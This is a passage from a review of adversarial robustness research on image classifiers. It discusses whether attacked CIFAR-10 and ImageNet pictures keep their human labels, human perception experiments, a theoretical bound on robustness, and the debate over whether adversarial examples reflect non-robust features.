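Tramèr and colleagues concede that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but reply that even networks trained at radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable to their invariance attacks than an undefended network. However, the pictures in that test had been changed by 0.3 or 0.4, so the result does not show that a ball of radius 0.1 contains any digits that people would relabel. The MNIST results prove that a certified network can be wrong inside its certified ball, but they give little evidence of how often this happens with photographs at ordinary radii.

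### A ceiling for CIFAR-10

Researchers have generally assumed that a change of 8/255 does not alter the human label of a CIFAR-10 picture. Addepalli and colleagues, for example, expect the human label to change only at larger radii, such as 16/255. *RobustBlack* (2024) builds the assumption into its definition of robust accuracy, which requires every picture in the perturbation set to keep its true label.

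Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give reason to doubt it. Their best network is the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, at 73.71%. To find out how far more computation could raise that score, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

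L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E.

For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that E, the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation and data, is 0.48. A straight line fitted to their networks, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, where L is the loss, converts this to an accuracy of about 90%, so one picture in ten would still be misclassified. Another formula they fitted puts E at 0.52, which corresponds to 87% accuracy. Both figures extrapolate far beyond any existing network. They estimate that getting near the accuracy ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network needed.

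### Three people and 2,629 pictures

A ceiling below 100% could reflect a weakness of the networks or attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Only three people, all members of the research team, labelled the attacked versions, along with GPT-4. Each labeller chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions too.

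On average, people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, and GPT-4 labelled about 44% correctly. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The remaining 727 were *invalid adversarial images*, attacked pictures that no longer fit their original label to human viewers. About 39% of these were "deceptive", because most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others were "ambiguous" and showed nothing clearly.

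| Result under attack | Pictures | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network wrong, picture valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, picture ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network wrong, picture deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from these answers that human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The estimate assumes that people would label all 7,371 other pictures correctly, which nobody checked. The attack was also aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might well lower their accuracy further.

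About a third of the human errors would probably have occurred without the attack. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so they must have mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the originals too, depending on whether the 25% means percentage points or a proportion. The pictures are tiny, and the network had mislabelled about 630 of them without any attack. The close match between the two estimates may therefore be partly luck.

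Still, the deceptive pictures are hard to dismiss. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives a similar anecdote, in which a lecture audience saw two successfully attacked pictures and a short list of classes, and chose the model's wrong label for both. Two pictures and a short list prove very little, and a larger study with people from outside the field would be much stronger evidence than either result.

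### How invalid images bias a benchmark

In a deceptive picture, the attack has turned a horse into something that most people call a dog, and the network calls it a dog too. This case belongs in the bottom right cell of the table at the start of the section, so the network has made no error, but the benchmark marks its answer wrong. The benchmark would mark the network correct only if it answered "horse", which would be an invariance-based error.

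If the 284 deceptive pictures are typical of what a larger group would see, h is at least 2.8%, and a classifier that always agreed with people could score no more than about 97%. The ambiguous pictures lower the maximum score further, because they have no correct class but the benchmark still counts only the old class as correct.

A network can keep its label for pictures that people relabel, so Bartoldson and colleagues go too far when they conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible. One MNIST network trained at a radius of 0.4 had a robust accuracy of 90%, although a classifier that agreed with people could hardly have exceeded 12%. A CIFAR-10 network might also pass 90%, but part of its score would then come from disagreeing with people.

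The benchmark probably understates robustness most for the best networks, because attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. It can also overstate robustness. Nobody examined the balls around the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and some may contain pictures that people would label differently but the network labels the same.

Benchmarks have not changed in response. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still defined robust accuracy by the original label throughout the ball.

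### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a smaller radius. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a test in which people could tell that a picture had been attacked most of the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255, but did poorly with smaller changes. People rarely relabel a picture when they cannot see the change, so a radius below 4/255 would probably remove most invalid images. It would also exclude many changes that do not alter people's labels, including many of those behind the 1,902 valid failures. No single radius suits every picture, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, as Jacobsen and colleagues found.

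Bartoldson and colleagues instead keep the radius and delete the invalid images. Their network's score then rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. But each new leaderboard entry would need its own human study, and deletion removes only images that had been counted as the network's errors.

Having people check a type of attack takes less work than having them check every picture it produces. For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified 25 photographs at each strength of an attack that covers pictures with geometric patterns. They were over 93% accurate at every strength, so the attack seems to leave most pictures recognisable. A check like this could not show that AutoAttack's images are valid in general, because which ones are invalid depends on the network under attack.

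A more ambitious remedy is to restrict the attack itself to images that keep their true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) builds this restriction into its definition of an adversarial perturbation. To apply the definition automatically, a computer has to recognise when the true label has changed. Addepalli and colleagues use LPIPS for this purpose in training. They found that the usual version of LPIPS could not distinguish pictures that keep their human label from pictures that lose it, but a version computed with an adversarially trained network could. So the method needs a fairly robust network to begin with.

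The tests at 16/255 rely on attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack. Gradient attacks on a robust network tend to add features of another class to the image, which random patches do not do. However, attacks without gradients may miss real robustness errors that a gradient attack would have found.

Training also needs a remedy, because adversarial training generates its own attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that ten steps of PGD turned into an animal that could be a horse or a dog. Ordinary adversarial training would still use the label "horse". At large radii, Addepalli and colleagues instead use a blend of the network's predictions for the original picture and for a strongly perturbed copy, which allows the network's prediction to change partly.

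Tramèr and colleagues tried data augmentation. During training, they rotated and shifted each digit slightly before adding the perturbation, so that the network could rely less on accidental regularities in the original images. The resulting networks agreed with people more often about relabelled digits, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

### Pictures that no longer show anything

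All these remedies concern changes within a fixed radius. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) instead studies changes of at least a set size. Its attack moves a picture at least that far from the original while lowering the loss for the correct label, so that the network keeps its answer. On CIFAR-10, at an l2 distance of 16, which is 32 times the usual test radius, the pictures look like coloured noise. The attacked ResNet-18 still gave all of them their original labels with nearly 100% confidence.

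To estimate what people would see, Borji used a second network that had played no part in the attack. It recognised 48.5% of the attacked pictures but only about 15% of pictures with random noise of the same size, so the attack damages pictures less than plain noise does. A pilot with five people also showed a large gap between people and the attacked network.

If people see only noise in a picture, they assign it no class, so it is not an invariance-based adversarial example as defined here. A standard classifier has to name some class, so its confidence is a more serious fault than the label it gives. Detectors that rely on this confidence flagged none of the pictures. A detector that compares the network's internal features for a picture with those for ordinary pictures flagged all of them, until Borji adapted the attack to evade it. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success.

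## How steady human judgement is under small changes

A pair of pictures is a robustness error only if people give both the same label. The attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that misled three human labellers suggest that this premise sometimes fails, and several groups have tested it on more people. Their results seem to conflict mostly because the groups asked people different questions. Someone who must choose between "cat" and "truck" for a photograph of a vase may lean towards "cat" and still see a vase. The premise fails only if people stop answering "vase" when that is one of the options.

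### Brief glimpses

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used ImageNet photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The researchers attacked ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They put a layer in front of each network to blur the picture away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. The perturbations had an l-infinity size of 32 out of 255 levels, eight times the usual ImageNet radius.

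The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black and white patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons. They made more mistakes on pictures with adversarial perturbations than on the originals. Any strong noise might have this effect, so the researchers also tested each perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength but destroys its fit with the picture. On two networks that were not used to make the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded in 57% to 89% of cases, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

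People also made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference in error rate of 4 to 9 percentage points for this design, with 38 participants.

In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, participants saw an aeroplane that the attack had perturbed towards "dog", and had to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The perturbation therefore influenced which class they chose, as well as any effect it had on image quality. The result does not show that anyone mistook an aeroplane for a dog, because participants could not answer "aeroplane".

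Elsayed and colleagues judge that their perturbations generally do not change the class for a viewer with unlimited time, so they treat the unhurried label as correct and the hurried one as a mistake. If we treat hurried viewers as the classifier f and unhurried viewers as the oracle g, the hurried viewers make robustness errors too. Anyone who uses human judgement as the oracle therefore needs to state the viewing time.

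Part of the effect remained when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit. The 50 participants mislabelled 13.5% of the attacked pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers suggest that perturbations this strong may partly hide the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told most of their 1,800 participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, and asked them to guess its answers. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently classifies as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". These patterns have no original human label that a change could alter. Other experiments used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with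 a misleading surface texture.

In every experiment, more than 80% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that each person agreed with it only rarely. With 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, a participant who chose the machine's label for two pictures counted as agreeing, and one who did so for a single picture counted as half a person. People guessing at random would show about 45% agreement by this measure. The table compares the original figures with the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

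| Pictures and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
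| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered texture, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The digits come closest to a robustness error because each had an obvious original label. But the researchers excluded that label and asked participants which digit they would pick if their first impression were not allowed, so the answers cannot show that anyone's first impression had changed. Even then, participants chose the network's label only about five percentage points more often than chance.

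How often people agreed with the network on the abstract patterns also depended on the wrong labels offered. Dujmović and colleagues gave people four labels to choose from for each of ten patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared visible features with the pattern, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. One pattern, a glowing orange curve, came with the labels "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". People could apparently use colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels but not to identify the one the network had chosen. For a new set of static pictures made to fool ImageNet networks, agreement was at chance.

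Zhou and Firestone do not claim that people literally saw bagels. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A standard classifier cannot make this distinction because it has to return a class. They also doubt that people could see a gibbon in the best-known adversarial picture, a panda with a faint change to every pixel.

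### Forced choices with unlimited time

The main experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues combined much smaller changes with unlimited viewing. People saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. No pixel value differed from the original by more than 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, depending on the trial. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments, which differed in the pair they compared:

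- *A cat made more or less cat-like.* One version raised the networks' score for "cat" and the other lowered it. People chose the first in about 53% to 55% of trials, but they might have preferred it because it looked sharper.
- *Another object pushed towards "cat".* The second version carried the same perturbation, mirrored from left to right. The predicted choice rose to 55% to 57%. The attacked version looked more distorted, though a further test suggested that people were not choosing by distortion.
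- *Another object pushed towards "cat" or "truck".* People judged the same pair once for each class. The predicted choice was again 55% to 57%. A general preference for one version cannot explain this, because the answers depended on the question. But asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is odd, and people may interpret it differently.

These figures are averages over all four strengths. At a strength of 2 levels, half the usual ImageNet radius, people in the last experiment made the predicted choice in 52% of trials, which is statistically reliable but only two percentage points above chance. A network that was not used to create the perturbations made the predicted choice in 85.3% of trials.

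Participants made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single attacked pictures, even at 16 levels. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their forced choices were arbitrary, and that people still clearly see the original class.

A small change to a picture can alter a forced choice without altering the label. Suppose a classifier scores a picture 9.0 for "vase" and 1.0 each for "cat" and "truck". A perturbation that raises the "cat" score to 1.2 leaves the label at "vase". But if the only options are "cat" and "truck", the same perturbation breaks the tie in favour of "cat". People's answers are noisier, so a similar shift would make them choose "cat" only slightly more often than "truck". The experiments show that people are somewhat sensitive to such changes,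 but not that people change their label.

### Changes found with a robust network

The best evidence against the premise that small changes leave the human label unaltered comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, then pressed one of nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The original class was always among the choices. The researchers mixed in plain circles and triangles to measure how often each person pressed a random button, and corrected the results for these lapses.

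PGD attacks on four versions of ResNet50 produced the perturbations. One version was trained normally and the other three adversarially, at l2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. Some perturbations only pushed the network away from the original class, while others pushed it towards a chosen class. Each perturbation's l2 size was capped, with caps of up to 30 in the main tests.

Perturbations from the ordinary network left people's answers almost unchanged. With perturbations of l2 size 30 from the robust network, which was trained at radius 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. Targeted perturbations of that size drew about 60% of answers to the chosen class, compared with 11% for random guessing. That baseline is generous, since a person who clearly sees a dog should seldom answer "crab". Blending in a photograph of the target class had no noticeable effect at the same l2 sizes,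 so the robust network's perturbations changed people's answers much more efficiently.

The effect also appeared with other sets of images. Targeted changes succeeded 51% of the time on different pictures of the same nine classes, 55% on pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% when the starting picture was pure noise. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the untargeted effect, so it is unlikely to be only an illusion caused by a brief glimpse, like the one in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues. But someone who looked for longer than 800 milliseconds might still recognise the original animal.

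People were steadier than the robust networks. The researchers tested the perturbations on a second network of the same type, trained from a different random start, and found that it typically took about twice the perturbation to disrupt people as much as this network. If this holds for individual pictures, a robust network can change its label at size 10 on a picture that people would not relabel until size 20. Changes between these sizes would be robustness errors. However, the factor of two compares averages, so it doesn't show which pictures those are.

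A high disruption rate does not show that people agree on a new class either. If 90% of answers are something other than "dog", they could be spread over eight other animals, and there was no button for "none of these". The targeted result is more informative, but its average of 60% is below the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required for relabelled digits. Some pictures would pass that test and others would have no agreed class. Many may have had too few viewers to tell, since each picture needed answers from only two people.

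### Whether a change of 30 is small

The pixel values in this experiment run from 0 to 1, and each picture has 150,528 of them. If a perturbation of l2 size 30 changes every value by the same amount, that amount is

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 of the 255 levels. If it changes some values more than others, the average absolute change is lower and the largest changes are higher. A perturbation of this size could, for instance, change every value by 0.2 across 15% of the picture. That should be enough to draw faint but recognisable features of another animal.

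Gaziv and colleagues call a change of l2 size 30 small because they put the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130 and estimate that random noise up to size 30 does not affect people's recognition of objects. Raising every pixel value by 0.1 would also be a larger change. But 30 is 15 times the l2 radius of 2 used in ImageNet tests, and about five times the distance to the furthest corner of the l-infinity ball at 4/255. The experiment therefore shows that a change that is small compared with the distance between photographs can alter what people report, but not that people are unreliable inside the usual test balls.

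The effect begins well below a size of 30. With the network trained at radius 3, targeted perturbations drew more than 10% of answers to the chosen class once they reached a size of about 9, or about 6 levels per value if spread evenly. That size is still four and a half times the usual l2 radius.

These numbers do not set a safe limit for human judgement, because the attack searched for weaknesses in a network and the researchers then tried the results on people. A better model of human vision might find smaller changes that work, so Gaziv and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds on human sensitivity. They leave open whether every picture has a small change that works, and whether the same changes work on different people.

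### Later experiments

A robust network can also be used to find image changes that help people classify pictures. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, adjusted pictures to raise a robust network's score for the correct class. People sorting animals into 16 categories became more accurate when the changes had an l2 size of 10, and more accurate still at 20. Ordinary image enhancement made larger changes, with average sizes from 26 to 106, but did not improve accuracy.

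Talbot and colleagues then used the method to teach people to classify moths, skin lesions and tissue samples, starting with easy, enhanced pictures and gradually making them harder. On unaltered test pictures, these learners beat chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than a control group's. The sorting result matters more for the premise that small changes leave human labels unchanged. A small perturbation may change a person's answer by correcting a mistake they made about the original, so a changed answer does not always mean they were deceived.

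In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) measured brain activity instead of labels. They recorded from macaque inferior temporal cortex, which handles a late stage of object recognition. They used a network to make image perturbations designed to raise activity at a chosen recording site without changing it at neighbouring sites. At one site, the original pictures produced 54 to 294 spikes a second, and the perturbed ones averaged 514. The researchers could barely see the changes to the pictures.

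The experiment with monkeys shows that small changes to a picture can have large effects deep in the visual system. But the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, so it does not show that they would have sorted the pictures differently. A strong response at one site may not change the category they see.

In two further studies, the network used to design a picture also mattered. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that robust models of brain activity produced changes with a visible meaning, whereas even the most robust of the standard models did not. The pictures are candidates for later tests on people. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people were better at classifying pictures synthesised from a robust network than those from a standard one. Both results fit the contrast Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo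 found, but neither study tested whether changing a photograph makes people abandon its original label.

### A bound for every classifier

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove that any rule for sorting images into classes, including human judgement, must be sensitive to small changes on most images of nearly every class.

Their theorem covers all possible images of n by n pixels, with h values per pixel and a finite number of levels. They call a class *interesting* if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images. For any c above 0, fewer than a share 2e^(−2c²) of the images in an interesting class keep their label under every change to at most

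2 + c × n × √h

values. The proof is about how sets of images grow:

1. Link two images if they differ in exactly one value.
2. Pick out the robust images of a class, meaning those from which no path of up to k links leaves the class.
3. Add every image within k links of them. By definition, all of these are still in the class.
4. In a space with so many dimensions, this step makes the set grow by a large factor. Since it still has to fit inside the class, the robust images can only be a small part of the class.

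For colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, setting the share to 1% gives c ≈ 1.63 and a limit of about 633 changed values, or 0.4% of the total. More than 99% of the images in any interesting class are therefore within that many changes of an image with a different label. A second theorem gives a limit of about 6.3 on the l2 distance when each value has 256 levels. That is far below 30 and close to the l2 distance from the centre of the usual l-infinity ball to its corners.

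To apply this to people, Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who sees one image at a time and either gives it a label or leaves it unlabelled. The room stores each answer, so a repeated image always gets the same answer. They assume that at least half of all possible images would get no label, which is plausible because a randomly generated image almost always looks like static. The labelled images then form an interesting class, and a small change can turn most of them into unlabelled images.

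The theorem counts every possible image equally, so its result need not hold for photographs. For example, among all black and white pictures with 10,000 pixels, a class could contain those with fewer than 5,000 white pixels. Most members have just under 5,000, and about 99% of the class would leave it after at most 130 pixel changes. The all-black picture is also in the class, but it needs 5,000 changes. Similarly, the theorem does not rule out that most images people can label are noisy ones they can only just make out, while clear photographs lie far from any boundary.

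A small change that alters human judgement need not turn one object into another. The neighbour of a labelled image may have no class at all, and such pairs do not count as robustness errors. To illustrate small changes that carry meaning, Dai and Gifford draw the outline of a parachute over a photograph and over random noise. The drawing changes few values, so its l0 size is small, but they concede that its l2 size can be large. They rightly conclude that a vision system aligned with people should not resist every small change. Experiments are needed to find out how often an ordinary photograph has such a neighbour within a test ball.

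### Errors that remain

If people see a crab in the altered picture of a dog, the pair is not a robustness error. But a network can still be wrong about another picture in the same ball. Suppose people call x and x′ dogs and a third picture, x″, a crab. A network that labels x "dog" and x′ "frog" is wrong about x′, regardless of what people see in x″.

The perturbations that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo made with an ordinary network changed the network's answers but hardly changed those of people who saw the same pictures and chose among the same nine classes. These human answers to the altered pictures are the evidence that the network made errors. The slight bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found in people does not change this, because a person who leans towards "cat" over "truck" for a picture of an omelette still calls it an omelette.

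Attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on other networks do. A changed label from a robust network is therefore weaker evidence of an error until someone has asked people what the altered picture shows.

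## Whether the model is mistaken or using patterns people ignore

Calling a changed label an error assumes that people's labels are correct. Suppose people keep their label for a perturbed photograph of a dog, but the network switches to "frog" because the perturbation added a pattern that helps to tell frogs from dogs in ordinary photographs. If people can't see the pattern, it is less obvious that the network has malfunctioned.

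Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial examples arise because models use predictive patterns that people ignore. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any function that turns a picture into a number a *feature*. One example is a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all pictures. For two classes with labels y of −1 and +1, a feature f is

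- *ρ-useful* if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for a ρ above 0;
- *γ-robustly useful* if E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for a γ above 0;
- *useful but non-robust* if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but the second average is below 0.

E is the average over pictures and their labels, and Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations of x.

Suppose furriness and a fine pattern of light and dark pixels both have a usefulness of 0.5. If a perturbation can lower y · f(x) by at most 0.1 for furriness, the robust usefulness of furriness is 0.4. If it can lower y · f(x) by 2 for the pattern, the pattern's robust usefulness is −1.5, so an attacker can make the pattern indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards the network equally for using either feature.

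The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Gabriel Goh combines a robust, useful feature with a fragile one unrelated to the class. The combination counts as useful and non-robust, although only its robust part helps predict the class. The claim that models use informative patterns people ignore therefore depends more on the experiments than on the definition.

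### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

The main experiment has six steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class t for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule under which, for example, every dog gets the target "frog".
3. Within a small distance ε of the picture x, find the altered picture x′ that minimises the network's loss L(x′, t), so that the network labels it t.
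4. Store the altered picture with the label t. People still see a dog, so the label "frog" looks wrong to them.
5. Train a new network on these pictures and labels alone, using ordinary training.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test pictures with their usual labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test pictures.

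| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is more striking because the visible content in that training set consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that learned only what people see would label every test dog a frog and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned from the perturbations. Its training images paired the faint frog pattern with the label "frog", and real photographs of frogs contain that pattern too.

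This also helps explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Networks trained separately on similar photographs tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network.

### What the experiment says about the right label

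The experiment shows that standard attacks add patterns that predict the target class in ordinary photographs, but not that the target label is right for the perturbed picture. A pattern that normally accompanies frogs is no longer evidence of a frog once an attack has put it into a photograph of a dog, just as a high thermometer reading is no longer good evidence of a fever if the patient has held the thermometer against a lamp.

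The experiment relies on human labels. A feature is useful if it correlates with y, the human-supplied label in the dataset, and the new network's 43.7% accuracy is measured against those same labels. So Ilyas and colleagues accept the human label as the standard for ordinary photographs, and question only the assumption that a network must use the same features people use to reach it. By that standard, "frog" is still the wrong label for the perturbed image of a dog.

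Ilyas and colleagues' explanation affects what might fix the error. If a network relied on accidents of its training set, more data should help. But if a pattern also predicts the class in new photographs, the network will still learn it from more data, so training has to discourage the network from using it. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people choose which changes count as small, and so which features count as robust.

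### Replies and counterexamples

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. The original team's reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), illustrates the problem with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which a perturbation can change by 0.1.

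With random targets, the feature has the same average for both labels before the attack. Afterwards, its average is 0.1 among pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog". A network that learns this slight difference will classify real cats and dogs correctly using a robust feature. This cannot happen with swapped labels, because a dog labelled "cat" still has a value of −0.9, so the feature is associated with the wrong class.

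Goh tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a classifier on only ten simple features from a robust linear model. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets but only 6.8% with fixed targets, which is below chance. Visible features may therefore account for a good part of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets, and more complex ones might account for more. He found no sign that visible features contribute to the 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets.

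Eric Wallace suggested in another comment that the second network merely copies the first, since networks can learn from wrong labels in other settings too. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying improves accuracy on real photographs only if the copied associations hold in those photographs. For example, a mediocre network may label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A network trained on that label learns the same association, which often works for real frogs. The reply is sound, but the example shows that a useful pattern may lie outside the object.

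The most important counterexample comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He made perturbations that fool one network but teach another nothing about the target class. His attack minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target class t. The second pushes ten other networks fᵢ, trained from different random starts, to keep predicting the original class y. This discourages changes that would make networks in general predict t.

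At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack fooled the network it was built against 98.6% of the time. It produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. Training on PGD pictures gave 23.7% accuracy on unaltered test pictures, but training on pictures from his own attack gave 2.5%. The network trained on his pictures gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned the visible shapes but attached the wrong labels to them.

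Some adversarial examples therefore contain no useful evidence for the new label, so a hidden pattern can't justify the network's answer. Nakkiran also built a toy problem in which he thinks there is no fragile pattern to learn. The pictures are entirely black (−1) or entirely white (1), apart from pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel value. But a ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels changed its answer for almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, and became fragile only by learning to reproduce the wrong labels.

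Engstrom and colleagues accept these results, and the original paper already allowed for adversarial examples with other causes. They argue that removing such bugs will not be enough while networks also learn useful but fragile patterns. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their account of transfer, because a new network could not learn from the perturbations that did not fool other networks.

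### Do the patterns help outside supervised training?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the patterns are useful when a network learns without labels. They used another method from the same 2019 paper, which alters an unrelated photograph until an ordinary network's internal features for it match those of a training picture x, then gives it x's label. The result looks like the unrelated photograph but contains what the network uses to recognise x. Doing the same with an adversarially trained network produces pictures of "robust" features.

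The researchers trained networks on both kinds of picture, using ordinary supervised training and three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and diffusion removes added noise. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural pictures.

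On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with diffusion. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs when both were trained with labels. They transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

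Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for only one training method. This conclusion depends on their defining a truly useful feature as one that helps under every method. A faint texture might reliably predict "frog" but help little in filling in a missing patch. They did not repeat the test with relabelled pictures, so their result does not contradict the 43.7% figure. It does suggest that a network learns much less about a picture from these patterns than from shapes and colours.

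Li and colleagues also challenge the claim that robust features are enough for a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues had reported good robust accuracy after ordinary training on images limited to robust features. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, Li and colleagues measured only 12.4% robust accuracy for a network trained this way. Removing fragile patterns from the data evidently does not remove most of the vulnerability, so the training method or the network must also contribute.

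### Signal, noise or artefact

A pattern can predict a class without being a property of the things in that class. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has overlooked this possibility by treating every pattern as either signal or noise. He proposes a third category, *artefacts*, which result from the way a system processes its input but can still be useful for prediction.

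A network's "frog" pattern may partly be a product of how the network processes photographs of frogs. Such a product can still carry information. A lens flare, for instance, shows where the light source is, although the streak is not part of the scene. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. He had no visual migraines anywhere else during his time in Germany, so an aura always meant he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

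He warns against dismissing a pattern just because people cannot see it. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. These contrasts are real and may matter in courtship. Whether something is an artefact also depends on the purpose. A film director may want lens flares in a scene, while an astronomer would remove them.
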